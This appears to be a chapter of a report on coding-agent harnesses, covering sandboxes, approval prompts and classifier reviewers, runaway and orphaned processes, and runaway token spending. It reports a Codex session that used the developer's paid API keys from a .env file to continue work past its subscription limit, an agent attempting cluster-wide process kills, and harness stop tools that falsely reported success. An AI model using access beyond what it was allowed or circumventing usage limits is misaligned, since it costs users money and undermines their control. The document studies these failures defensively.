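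If the agent has a sandbox turned on, the harness runs the approved command inside it. On macOS, the harness uses Seatbelt, the system's own sandboxing framework, with a profile of permitted operations. On Linux, Codex CLI and Claude Code use Bubblewrap, which gives the process its own view of the file system and cuts its direct connection to the network. The process can write only to chosen folders. When a test tries to write to the home folder, the kernel blocks the write and returns an error such as "Read-only file system". The same limits apply to every process that the test starts.

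A sandbox has a clear advantage over a prompt because, as Anthropic explains, the operating system enforces the sandbox's boundary on the running process. The boundary holds even if an approved command does more than its name suggests. In Claude Code, however, it covers only shell commands. The tools that read and edit files follow the permission rules instead, and some helper programs run with the user's full access.

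Turning on a sandbox can also reduce the number of prompts. Claude Code has an auto-allow mode that runs most sandboxed commands without asking, on the grounds that the sandbox contains them. This is sensible for file access but not for resource use, because the sandbox doesn't limit memory or disk space, and skipping the prompt removes the user's only chance to question a command.

### Which agents have a sandbox on

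*Harness Engineering* covers ten coding agents and OpenClaw, a general assistant included for contrast. The table shows what each offers for commands run on the user's machine.

| Agent | Sandbox |
|---|---|
| Codex CLI | On by default |
| Claude Code, Gemini CLI | Built in, but off until the user turns it on |
| OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes | Depends on where the user chooses to run commands, such as in a container; Hermes has none for commands it runs directly on the machine |
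| Pi | None built in; available through extensions |
| Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw | None |

Current product documentation supports the first two rows. OpenAI says Codex normally runs in an operating-system sandbox on a local machine, with network access off by default. In its on-request setting, Codex prompts the user for approval when it needs to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI's *Permissions* says users can choose a read-only profile or remove the restrictions altogether. Anthropic's documentation says Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* says users enable that agent's sandbox with a command flag, an environment variable or a setting. The remaining rows are based on the July source code, and these products change quickly.

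Of the four agents from the major commercial model providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI), only Codex CLI has its sandbox on when a new user first runs it. The sandboxes also differ in what they restrict. By default, Gemini CLI's macOS sandbox blocks writes outside the project folder but allows network access, while Codex blocks both.

The lack of a sandbox is usually a design choice. None of Hermes's roughly 642,000 lines of code isolate local commands, whereas Codex CLI and Gemini CLI have thousands of lines of isolation code. According to Pi's documentation, a partial sandbox inside the agent "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". The warning is reasonable, but Pi also runs its built-in tools without asking, so a user who installs no extensions has neither a sandbox nor approval prompts.

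Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent with about a hundred lines of code, has limits on steps, cost and running time as its main built-in safeguards. Approval prompts are optional. *Harness Engineering* points out that these limits are too little for a developer's laptop. However, they address runaway work more directly than most permission rules do.

### Approval fatigue

When the sandbox is off or absent, approval prompts are the main protection, and they work only if people read them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

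Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show whether users review prompts carefully, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of them if 97% of the commands were fine. Anthropic accepts that most of the commands probably are fine. It is more telling that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they do push back when they have something substantial to read.

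Many users also reduce the number of prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that allows certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules cover every command that starts with `python` or `node`. Such a rule is almost the same as allowing any command, since a Python script can do whatever the user can. It also covers every later version of a script, including one the agent has just rewritten. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off.

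### The trial with 1,053 testers

To measure how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

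The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, a Claude Code feature in which a separate classifier model reviews each action in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed, so 110 commands, about one in ten, got past both.

The testers also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, but people who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

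The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be chance. But the testers had none of their own files at stake, which may have made them less careful than a developer at work, and they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The result is good evidence that people miss obvious dangers in a stream of prompts, but weaker evidence of how many a developer would miss on a real project.

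Anthropic also makes the classifier, and published the trial to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. An independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic reported for ordinary use.

The trial's main weakness for resource exhaustion is that Anthropic does not list the planted commands, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them would have filled a disk or started too many processes. The classifier's stated targets are actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. A test run with too many workers fits none of these categories, at least until it crashes the machine.

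Anthropic's study of real sessions has a similar limit. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm from 0 to 10, and "serious" meant 7 or more, such as deleting rows from a production database. A reversible action confined to the local workspace scored 0. Filling a project folder with log files is reversible, so it would probably score near the bottom. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

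In one incident that Anthropic describes from its own offices, Claude tried during a long session to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of containers on a computing cluster) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. The classifier stopped the commands. A reviewer can see from commands like these that they would destroy other people's work, but it is harder to see in advance that a command will exhaust resources.

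Many users now rarely see a prompt. Claude Code's auto mode began as a research preview on 24 March 2026, according to the Japanese technology site @IT. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, except for users who had already chosen another default. Its classifier ignores rules as broad as the one for `python`, and Claude Code returns to manual prompts after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Codex CLI also offers an automatic reviewer, but sends prompts to the user by default.

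### Judging a command before it has used anything

The user and the classifier both decide whether to approve a command before it runs. How much memory and disk space it will use depends on the size of the input data, the number of processor cores, how many times a loop repeats and what else is running, little of which appears in the command's text. Reading the whole script helps, but no general method can determine from a program's text even whether it will ever stop.

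The AI Scientist's terabyte of checkpoints shows that a reviewer may have little to notice. The command was ordinary, and the edit only made the script save its progress more often. To see the problem, a reviewer would have had to work out how much space the checkpoints would take in total.

Commands that are each reasonable can also exhaust a machine's resources together. Suppose an agent starts a web server that needs 600 MB of memory, finds that its tests fail, and starts the server again after each of its next nineteen attempts without stopping the earlier copies. The user sees the same harmless command twenty times, but the servers together use 12 GB. Copies can build up even more easily if a rule allows the command after the first approval.

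While a command runs, a sandbox checks where each write goes but not how much the program has already written. Neither approval prompts nor host sandboxes set resource quotas inside the agent, and Li and colleagues list such quotas among the protections the agent lacks.

Prompts offer some protection against resource exhaustion. A developer may well question a command that asks for 64 parallel workers or downloads a very large dataset, because the quantity is visible in the command. Each prompt also brings the developer back to the keyboard, where they are likely to notice a slow machine. That second benefit is shrinking. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Prompts also pause only the agent, so background processes it has already started keep running while the harness waits for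 an answer.

### The friction of a strict sandbox

Many sandboxes are off by default, even though they may restrain agents more reliably than approval prompts. The usual reason given is that they break ordinary work. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring.

Claude Code's documentation lists many tools that fail in its sandbox. Docker does not work. Jest, a common JavaScript test runner, can hang unless the user turns off a component that watches files for changes. Most database clients cannot connect, even to servers the user has allowed, because they do not use the sandbox's network proxy. Package installation fails until someone allows the registry. An agent that meets these errors may conclude that the project is broken and try to fix code that already works.

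The developer then has to loosen the sandbox or do without it. *Claude Code Sandbox*, a working note from the software company makandra, describes a project whose tests needed a database. The company gave sandboxed commands access to all of the machine's local sockets, which programs use to exchange data. It considered the risk acceptable because otherwise Claude Code could not run the tests or would have to work outside the sandbox more often.

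In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of strict restrictions. They ran twelve language models, each in a fixed harness, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of practical command-line work. Each model tried every task three times under each of three conditions, for 9,612 scored runs.

In the first condition, the agent had administrator rights, an open network and a writable file system. In the second, it ran as an ordinary user, with the network and file system still open. The third applied a strict policy modelled on the security controls of large organisations. The agent ran as an ordinary user and could not regain administrator rights. It could write only to its workspace and a few other folders, and could connect only to 205 approved internet domains and its model's provider. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, which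 they discovered through ordinary error messages. Processor, memory and storage allowances stayed at each task's normal settings, so the experiment measured the effect of restricting agents' access, not of limiting their computing resources.

Every model did worse and cost more under the strict policy than with no restrictions. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success rate, from 73.4% of runs to 55.1%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest, from 82.0% to 74.9%, but its costs rose by 167%. The smallest cost increase for any model was 16%.

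Some of the loss was unavoidable, because the strict policy made seven tasks impossible. Six of them required the agent to put software or other files in a system folder that the policy made read-only. Davidovich and colleagues therefore also reported results for the other 82 tasks, all of which they had shown to be solvable under the policy. They counted a failed run as a timeout if it used at least 95% of the task's allotted time.

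| Condition (82 solvable tasks) | Success | Timeout | Wrong solution | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary user | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strict policy | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

The strict policy lowered scores on these tasks by 7.4 percentage points, of which 5.6 came from removing administrator rights alone. An agent on a developer's machine normally runs as an ordinary user already, so the more relevant figure is the remaining 1.8 points lost on average to the further restrictions on files, network and privileges. Four of the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, scored slightly higher under the strict policy than as an ordinary user, but with three attempts per task, differences this small may be noise.

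The effect differed greatly between tasks. For 50 of the 82, the benchmark's own reference solution still worked under the strict policy, and success on these fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. For the other 32, the reference solution failed, for example because it installed software system-wide or used a blocked website. Success on those fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost rose to 2.6 times its normal level. The complaint about failed builds and blocked installs is therefore correct, but it applies to tasks whose usual solution needs something the policy blocks.

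Davidovich and colleagues also compared successful runs of the same task by the same model, and found that those under the strict policy took 13% longer and used 26% more tokens. Runs that hit a blocked network address averaged more than ten refusals, partly because agents and installers kept retrying addresses that had already failed. A sandbox can therefore make an agent slower and more expensive to run, which is a good reason to tell the agent what the limits are. Claude Code already names the blocked address in the command's result.

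A laptop usually has the project's tools installed already, so an agent there needs fewer of the steps that the policy blocked on these test machines. But the test policy approved 205 domains, while Codex starts with the network off and Claude Code's sandbox starts with an empty list of allowed domains. An agent using either may therefore meet more refusals until the user or an automatic reviewer approves the addresses it needs.

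Davidovich and colleagues could predict most of the additional failures before running any agent, because 83.5% of them fell on the 32 tasks whose reference solutions had broken. A developer can do a similar check by running a project's installation, build and tests once inside the sandbox. If they pass, an agent will probably work almost as well there. If they fail, the errors show which folders and addresses the project needs.

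## Runaway and abandoned processes, 2025 to 2026

Approval prompts and sandboxes do not count the processes a command starts or check that they end. In 2025 and 2026, developers reported many runaway and abandoned processes on their own machines, mostly in forum posts and bug reports. Nearly every report describes one user's experience, so the reports show how these failures happen but not how often.

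### A session that starts two more

Claude Code lets users set up hooks, commands that the harness runs automatically at fixed points. According to Anthropic, `SessionStart` and `SessionEnd` hooks each run once per session. One developer used a `SessionEnd` hook to summarise each conversation, but it did not always fire. According to offbyone42 in *Accidentally created my first fork bomb with Claude Code*, a `SessionStart` hook was supposed to catch the conversations that the first hook missed.

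According to AI Paper Delta's summary of the post, the new hook launched two background sessions of Claude Code. Each session fired the same hook as it started, launching two more. The developer left the computer at 2 a.m. and came back at 11 to a hot machine that did not respond to the mouse or keyboard. Hundreds of copies of Claude Code were running, and they had added about $600 to the bill. The developer had to force a restart.

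How fast such a loop grows depends on how many copies each copy starts. If each one starts one more and waits for it, as The AI Scientist's relaunching script did, there are n + 1 copies after n generations. If each starts two, the total is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^n = 2^(n+1) − 1

Suppose each copy uses 200 MB and the machine has 32 GB of memory, which is enough for about 160 copies.

| Generation | Each starts one | Each starts two |
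|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 copies, 0.4 GB | 3 copies, 0.6 GB |
| 3 | 4 copies, 0.8 GB | 15 copies, 3 GB |
| 5 | 6 copies, 1.2 GB | 63 copies, 12.6 GB |
| 6 | 7 copies, 1.4 GB | 127 copies, 25.4 GB |
| 7 | 8 copies, 1.6 GB | 255 copies, 51 GB |

With a new generation every ten seconds, the first loop fills the memory in about 27 minutes (about 160 generations) and the second in 70 seconds (seven generations).

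If every copy in the first loop ended as soon as it had started the next, only one or two would ever run at once. But in the second loop, the number of running copies would keep doubling even if every older copy had ended, because the newest generation makes up more than half of all the copies ever started.

Doubling produces hundreds of sessions after seven to nine generations. That probably took minutes, so the developer's machine may have been unusable for most of the night.

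The fault was in the user's configuration, which the harness followed correctly, regardless of who wrote the hook. AI Paper Delta describes the hook's code as AI-generated, but offbyone42's comments do not mention this. The developer deleted the hook and now uses a batch job, which new sessions do not trigger. A hook can also prevent the loop by setting an environment variable before it starts a session and doing nothing if the variable is already set. The new session normally inherits the variable, so its own hook does not start another.

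Claude Code limits how deeply sub-agents can start further sub-agents. Anthropic has fixed two gaps in that limit, so resumed sub-agents now keep their original depth and forked ones now count towards the limit. But a session that a hook launches from the shell is probably a new top-level session, which the limit would not cover.

### Losing track of child processes

To find what a command has left running, a harness has to list the command's child processes, then their children, and so on. On macOS, Claude Code does this with a program called `pgrep`. The command `pgrep -P 635` should list the children of process 635. The search normally ends when it reaches processes that have no children.

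*Fixing Claude Code's process forking bug*, a developer's account, describes a Mac on which the harness's search for child processes did not end. The harness used `pgrep -P` to list a process's children, then repeated the call for each result. The developer had moved from an Intel Mac to a newer model, and an old version of `pgrep` from a package called proctools was copied over with their other files. That version ignored the `-P` option and returned every process on the system. With 500 processes running, the first call would return 500 process IDs, so the harness would make 500 more calls, each returning at least 500 IDs. The next round would need at least 250,000 calls, each running as a separate process, which is far more than a Mac allows.

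Claude Code filled the terminal with errors about failing to start `pgrep`. The developer could not open another terminal window to investigate, or even a new browser tab, because both need a new process. The developer later wrote a short script that sets a limit of 1,000 processes before starting Claude Code. The next time the fault occurred, Claude Code reached that limit while the rest of the machine kept working.

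This left enough room to find the cause. Most of the extra processes were zombies, and nearly all had the same parent, Claude Code. A zombie is a process that has ended but whose parent has not yet collected its result. It uses almost no memory but stays in the kernel's list of processes and counts towards the user's limit. Killing Claude Code brought the total back to about 542.

The developer inferred the loop from the error messages and did not trace it in Claude Code's source. The explanation is still convincing because other users reported that removing proctools solved the problem. The same faulty program had caused large numbers of `pgrep` processes to build up in PM2, a tool for managing running programs. PM2 fixed this by always using the version of `pgrep` that comes with macOS.

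The user's setup and the harness were both responsible for this failure, and the model was not involved. The broken program was a leftover on the user's machine, but the harness ran whichever `pgrep` came first in the search path and apparently didn't limit the number of lookups.

OpenAI's desktop app for the Mac failed to clear finished child processes, known as zombies. In *Bug Report*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user counted 4,901 zombies under the app's main process. The user's account had 5,331 of its 5,333 permitted processes, and programs could no longer start new ones.

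*Codex desktop app on macOS continuously creates zombie SkyComputerUseService processes* describes what may be the same bug, in the same build of the app. Even when idle, the app launched a helper for a picture-in-picture feature about every 1.6 seconds, and each helper became a zombie when it exited. At that rate, 4,901 zombies would build up in a little over two hours. The first user blamed other helper programs, so the two reports may describe separate faults.

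Both reports point to the harness, which did not collect the exit statuses of its child processes. A memory cap would not have helped, since zombies use almost no memory. The second user stopped the leak by turning off picture-in-picture. The first user killed the app's main process. The Mac's first process then became the zombies' parent and collected their exit statuses, which cleared them at once.

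### Processes that start faster than they finish

Qoder is a code editor with AI agents. In *Runaway child processes (qoder + sh) accumulate (~1000+) leading to system-wide OOM*, a user on Ubuntu Linux reported that the kernel's out-of-memory killer ran several times within about two minutes. The kernel's log listed 1,088 `qoder` processes and 1,088 shells. The `qoder` processes together held about 24 GB of memory, but the kernel killed unrelated desktop programs first.

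The kernel scores each process separately, and the average `qoder` process held only about 22 MB, so a single larger program such as a browser would score far higher. Killing the browser would leave all the Qoder processes running, and the kernel might soon have to kill something else. The 24 GB total may be somewhat high, because adding up per-process figures counts shared memory more than once.

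The equal numbers suggest that each `qoder` process came with one shell, which would fit a harness that runs commands through shells and fails to clean up. But the kernel log doesn't show why the processes started. A model that kept requesting new commands could produce the same log, so it is unclear whether the harness or the model was at fault.

Processes can pile up even if every one of them eventually finishes. The average number running at once is

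number running = starts per second × seconds each one lasts

A harness that starts two searches a second will have one running on average if each takes half a second, and 400 if each takes 200 seconds. The searches share a disk and processor, so a backlog slows each search, which makes the backlog grow.

Two reports from 2025 describe similar pile-ups in Cursor, another code editor with agents. In *Cursor crashes after creating 100s of rg processes*, a user with a very large web project counted more than 400 copies of `rg`, a file-search program. Installing packages could trigger the pile-up, as could running Claude Code, even outside Cursor. Cursor may have started new searches in response to changes in the project folder before the old ones had finished, but the user did not establish this.

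*Cursor spawns hundreds of rg processes* reports that the same symptom appeared in a version from October 2025 whenever the user worked with Cursor's agent. Quitting the editor cleared the processes. Both reports suggest a fault in the editor rather than in the model's behavior. The first also suggests that an agent can overload a program it did not start, just by working on files the program watches.

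### Tool servers that outlive their session

Many agents get additional tools from tool servers, separate programs that might control a browser or query a database. Most of these servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The harness often starts a server as a child process on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it through its input and output. After answering a request, the server waits for the next one, so something has to end it when the session is over.

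*[Bug] All MCP server processes are orphaned after conversation ends*, a user's bug report, describes how Antigravity, Google's code editor for working with agents, left MCP servers running after a conversation ended. Antigravity started a shell, the shell started `npm` (a program that installs and runs JavaScript packages), and `npm` started the server. When the conversation ended, the part of Antigravity that had started the shell exited without stopping it. The shell, `npm` and the server all kept running as orphans, and the next conversation started a new set.

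After about 11 days, the user counted 1,706 leftover processes for one database server. The post gives an average of 65 MB per process and a total of 14.4 GB, but these cannot both be right, since 1,706 × 65 MB is about 111 GB. The counting command matches the shell and `npm` as well as the server, so there were probably fewer than 600 servers. The system's swap measurement is better evidence, and it fell by about 28 GB when the user killed the leftover processes.

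Codex had a similar problem with sub-agents. *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* (2026) follows it through the code:

1. Codex starts a sub-agent and gives it a session of its own.
2. The session starts a new copy of every tool server that the user has configured. A typical server needs two processes.
3. The sub-agent finishes, and Codex runs its shutdown routine. The routine ends the sub-agent's shell commands but does not touch the tool servers.
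4. Codex has code that would end the servers, but it runs only when no part of the program still refers to the connection. A forgotten reference remains, so the servers keep running.

The leftovers grow in proportion to the amount of work delegated. With twenty sub-agents, three tool servers and 35 MB per process:

20 sub-agents × 3 servers × 2 processes × 35 MB = 4.2 GB

Users had reported worse cases. One user with five tool servers on a machine with 64 GB of memory found 1,537 leftover Node processes (Node runs JavaScript outside a browser). These and 1,319 zombie processes, which take up almost no memory, used about 37 GB of memory and another 40 GB of swap. Another user had 213 leftover pairs of processes from a single browser-control server, using 13.6 GB.

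Two posts on OpenAI's forum describe the same leak. In *STDIO MCP Servers (Docker cmd) per sub-agent never release*, a user who ran tool servers in Docker containers saw tens of copies, and perhaps a hundred, during long sessions. The copies ended only when the user exited Codex. Their parent process is still running but no longer tracks them, so they are not strictly orphans. The Codex article, however, describes leftover processes whose parent has exited, so the details may depend on the Codex version or on how the user runs it.

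OpenAI needed several attempts to fix this. MintMCP's *MCP fixes and known issues in Codex* lists a release on 11 February 2026 that added process-group cleanup to prevent "orphan process storms". A version released in April cleaned up after disconnected clients but, according to the Codex article, did not cover sub-agents' sessions. Version 0.128.0, released on 30 April, added termination of local tool servers on shutdown.

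The harness was at fault in both products, but the size of the leak also depended on how many tool servers the user configured and how many sub-agents were started, a number the model often sets. Neither choice would normally take into account that finished sub-agents keep using memory.

Whether an agent's processes exit can also depend on the program the agent runs in. In *Claude Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal* (2026), a user reported that every sub-agent appeared as a full copy of Claude Code. The copies ended when their work was done in the Mac's own terminal, but stayed until the memory ran out in Cursor's built-in terminal. Cursor's support staff replied that this pointed to a bug in how their terminal manages processes, and suggested using the Mac's terminal until they had fixed it. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.153 Major Updates* (2026) lists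 a fix for a related fault on Windows, where closing the editor VS Code could leave Claude Code's processes and tool servers behind.

### Why stopping a process can miss its descendants

Programs stop other programs by sending them signals. A signal sent to one process affects only that process. Its children keep running unless the sender signals them too or the parent stops them before it exits. A request to terminate gives the parent time to stop its children, but a forced kill ends the parent before it can run any more code.

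An incident with GitNexus illustrates that a timeout has the same weakness. GitNexus is an add-on that indexes source code for agents, and it installs a hook that Claude Code runs before every search or shell command. The hook sometimes starts `lsof`, a program that lists open files, to check whether another program is using the index. It sets a one-second timeout for `lsof`. Claude Code forcibly kills the hook if it runs for more than ten seconds.

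Minidoracat (2026) found in *fix(hooks): bound db-lock probe subprocesses and gate probe behind hook slot* that Claude Code on a busy server sometimes killed the hook while it was waiting for `lsof`. This also ended the one-second timer that would have stopped `lsof`, because the timer was part of the hook. The orphaned `lsof` process then kept using the processor for minutes. Each orphan slowed the machine, which made the next hook more likely to run out of time and leave another. The server eventually had 114 orphaned copies of `lsof` and a load of 122 on 16 processor cores, meaning that about 122 tasks were running or waiting at once.

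The fix has the hook start `lsof` through `timeout`, a separate standard program that ends a command after a set period even if the hook has died, so an orphan can last only about three seconds. The new version also allows at most three of these checks at once per project. Minidoracat tested it by starting 20 hooks together and killing them all during the check, and five seconds later no `lsof` process remained. The project accepted the change on 11 June 2026, although a reviewer pointed out that another, longer-running child of the same hook still had the original weakness.

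The fault came from both the add-on, which relied on a timer that could die with the hook, and Claude Code, which killed the hook without killing its child processes. The model only made the tool calls that triggered the hook.

Aident AI's *Claude Code Using 20 GB RAM?*, a company blog post summarising bug reports from August 2026, describes a case in which the model played a larger part. An agent ran a text search with a complicated pattern containing several repeats such as `{0,16}`, which means "up to sixteen times". The search program, `ugrep`, used more and more memory while preparing the pattern, even when the file was empty. Claude Code's timeout for shell commands did not reliably stop the search, because it had become detached from the command that started it.

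The model chose the command, but few programmers would expect a search of an empty file to exhaust a machine's memory, and the harness's timeout should have limited the damage. The cause was also hard to find because `ugrep` is built into Claude Code and appears in the process list under Claude Code's version number. The person who reported the problem at first mistook it for a leaking sub-agent. Aident AI's account is weaker evidence than the tested GitNexus repair because the company sells a service for agents and relies on other people's reports.

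A stop can also fail when the agent requests it. In the stop-task experiment by Li and colleagues, Claude Code reported success while the process kept running, Codex CLI stopped the task, and Gemini CLI had no stop tool. A script replaced the model and issued the agent's own tool calls, so a model's poor decision could not explain a surviving process. The researchers ran Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0 in fresh containers and checked each container's process list instead of relying on the tool's reply.

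Codex CLI stops a process by sending the equivalent of Ctrl-C. This works well because a terminal passes Ctrl-C to every process in the group currently using it, so the signal can reach the program as well as the shell around it. In Gemini CLI, the model would have to kill the process with a shell command, but Gemini CLI supplies the identifier of the surrounding shell rather than the program's.

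The false report and the missing tool were faults in the harness, and Li and colleagues notified the vendors. The false report is worse in one respect, because it gives the model no reason to check. An agent that restarts a web server after every edit could leave a copy running each time while its task list shows them all as stopped.

Codex's good result applies only to shell tasks. Different code handles its tool servers, so Codex could stop a shell task precisely and still, at least in earlier versions, leave hundreds of servers running. Li and colleagues recommend that a task's identifier cover the process and all its descendants, and that the harness verify every stop.

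### Deciding what to end

Some processes should keep running after an agent finishes, so a harness cannot kill them all. For example, a developer may ask an agent to start a web server and then want to try the website. One of Anthropic's release notes describes a fix for background tasks that stopped too early. When several Claude Code agents worked as a team, tasks that one agent had started could die as soon as it finished its turn, even if the rest of the team still needed them.

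Users who clean up by hand also have trouble telling orphaned processes from those still in use. In *Codex Subagents spawn tons of MCP instances*, a user killed what looked like orphaned tool servers and got errors from a Codex session that was still running. The user then suggested telling the agents to remove orphaned servers after each run. The model would then be doing cleanup that the harness omits, and it could just as easily kill a server that another session is using.

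Claude Code now automatically ends idle background shell commands when memory runs short, according to Anthropic's release notes. The feature is on by default, and users can turn it off. This is a reasonable compromise for a forgotten web server, but it would not help with the runaway `ugrep`, because that process was not idle.

Codex has an option that addresses abandonment more directly. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.147.0-alpha.1* (2026) reports that one of Codex's helper programs can now exit when the input pipe from its parent closes. The kernel closes a process's pipes when the process dies, even after a forced kill, so the helper can detect its parent's death without receiving a signal. The method works only if the child is written to exit when the pipe closes, and it does nothing about a parent that stays alive but leaves its children running, as Codex did with its tool servers.

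For users whose machines are already slow, Anthropic's troubleshooting guide recommends restarting Claude Code in a safe mode that turns off hooks, plugins and tool servers. If resource use drops, one of them was responsible. Claude Code also displays a warning when the session's process uses more than 2.5 GB of working memory. That figure excludes child processes, so a small session can start a 20 GB search without triggering the warning.

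## Runaway spending on model calls

A coding agent can run up a large bill while the computer it runs on is almost idle, because the model runs on the provider's servers and the harness mostly sends text and waits for a reply. The operating system can count the bytes the harness sends, but not the tokens or what the provider charges for them. Killing the process frees its memory, but the provider still charges for the tokens already used.

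For each request, OpenAI charges for three kinds of tokens: input (text sent to the model), cached input (text the provider has recently processed and can reuse) and output. According to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*, OpenAI's November 2026 prices for GPT-6.2 Sol, its everyday model, are $2 per million input tokens, $0.10 per million cached tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest model, costs four times as much in each category. Many developers instead pay for a subscription with a usage allowance, which a runaway agent uses up before it costs them anything extra.

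### What it costs to wait

A language model retains nothing between requests, so the harness usually resends the whole conversation at every step. *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, an analysis by the software company Relux Works, gives the input cost of a job as the number of steps times the size of the conversation. Even a short command to check whether a build has finished requires the model to process the whole conversation again.

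An agent can avoid most of this by ending its turn and letting the harness notify it when the build is done. The alternative is polling, in which the agent keeps checking. Suppose the conversation is 200,000 tokens long, the build takes an hour, and the agent checks every 30 seconds:

120 checks × 200,000 tokens = 24 million input tokens

The table gives the input cost of that hour, with no caching and with the whole conversation in the cache.

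| Method | Sol, uncached | Sol, cached | Astra, uncached | Astra, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every 30 seconds | $48.00 | $2.40 | $192.00 | $9.60 |
| Check every 5 minutes | $4.80 | $0.24 | $19.20 | $0.96 |
| One notification | $0.40 | $0.02 | $1.60 | $0.08 |

These figures leave out the small amount of text that each check adds. On Sol, 120 replies of 100 tokens each would add about 12 cents in output charges.

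Real sessions are usually close to the cached figures. In Relux Works' own sessions, 97.8% of input tokens came from the cache. At that rate, the hour of frequent polling would cost about $3.40 on Sol. Ten agents polling for ten hours would cost about $340 and produce nothing useful.

The discount applies only to the part of a request that exactly matches the beginning of an earlier one. If the harness changes something near the start of the conversation, the provider reprocesses everything after that point at full price. OpenAI also doubles its input prices for long prompts.

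Retries cost more than polling because each failure adds its error messages to the conversation. If the conversation starts at C tokens and each attempt adds d, then n attempts send

n × C + d × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

The longest series of repeated tests that Zheng and colleagues counted had 56 runs. If the first attempt sent 50,000 tokens and each later one sent 2,000 more than the last, 56 attempts would send about 5.9 million tokens in total, more than half of them old test output. Doubling the number of attempts would roughly triple the total.

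Relux Works found a severe case of polling in Codex. An agent was waiting for its sub-agents in goal mode, in which Codex keeps restarting the model until it has met a goal. Codex restarted the model 173 times in 48 minutes, and each time the model reread between 120,000 and 470,000 tokens. The restarts ended only when the provider refused further requests.

The cause was mostly in the harness. Codex restarted the model 0.03 seconds after each turn and treated the model as waiting only if it had checked a live process. Codex had a pause tool, but by default only GPT-6 Astra could use it, and this agent used a different model.

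Across 3,808 sessions from July to September 2026, the 52 that used goal mode accounted for half of the 59.2 billion input tokens. Goal sessions averaged roughly 570 million tokens each, compared with 8 million for the others. Not all of the difference is waste, since people choose goal mode for long jobs. The figures come from one company's unpublished sessions, although the company links its explanation of the restarts to Codex's public source code.

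Sub-agents can multiply the cost of a long conversation too. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user compared two machines doing similar work overnight. One started 360 sub-agents from a long conversation and used 2.6 times as many tokens as the other, which started 352 from a new conversation. Another user read Codex's source code and found that sub-agents inherit most of the parent's conversation by default.

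### The Codex session that used a paid key

In mid-July 2026, the developer dev112 split a large image and video analysis job between ten Codex sessions. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (dev112, 2026) documents what happened with billing records and excerpts from one session's transcript. The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription, and each had instructions to keep working until its batch was complete. The instructions ruled out using the ChatGPT website. They did not mention OpenAI's API, which lets programs send requests to a model and charges by the token, because dev112 had no plans to use it.

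One session wrote Python scripts that sent the work to the API, using a key from the `.env` file in the project's top folder, where the developer's application kept its OpenAI and Google keys. The scripts could use either company's models, and both charged for the work.

On 19 July, the scripts made 1,917 requests to OpenAI and used 62.2 million tokens, costing about $453. dev112 could not determine how much the scripts' requests to Google cost because the application used the same Google key.

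The OpenAI account had a $600 monthly spend limit, with alerts at 80% and 100%, and a $600 monthly cap on automatic recharges. During the incident, it recharged automatically three times, for a total of $329.25. The July bill was $812.47. As far as dev112 could tell, the spend limit had only triggered notifications.

Codex's request log showed nothing unusual because it recorded only the requests that Codex made to its model. The Python scripts that Codex ran were child processes that contacted OpenAI and Google directly. dev112 found the charges on the billing page, and OpenAI's support staff confirmed that calls from such scripts count as API use, separate from the subscription.

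According to dev112, the session hit its subscription limit and then wrote the scripts to get around it. The cited line numbers suggest that the scripts came first, since their code begins at line 1 of the transcript and the message about the limit is at the end, around line 4,434. A session with no allowance left also can't query its model, so it can't write new code, although scripts it has already started can keep running. The transcript may begin after an earlier interruption, so dev112 could still be right.

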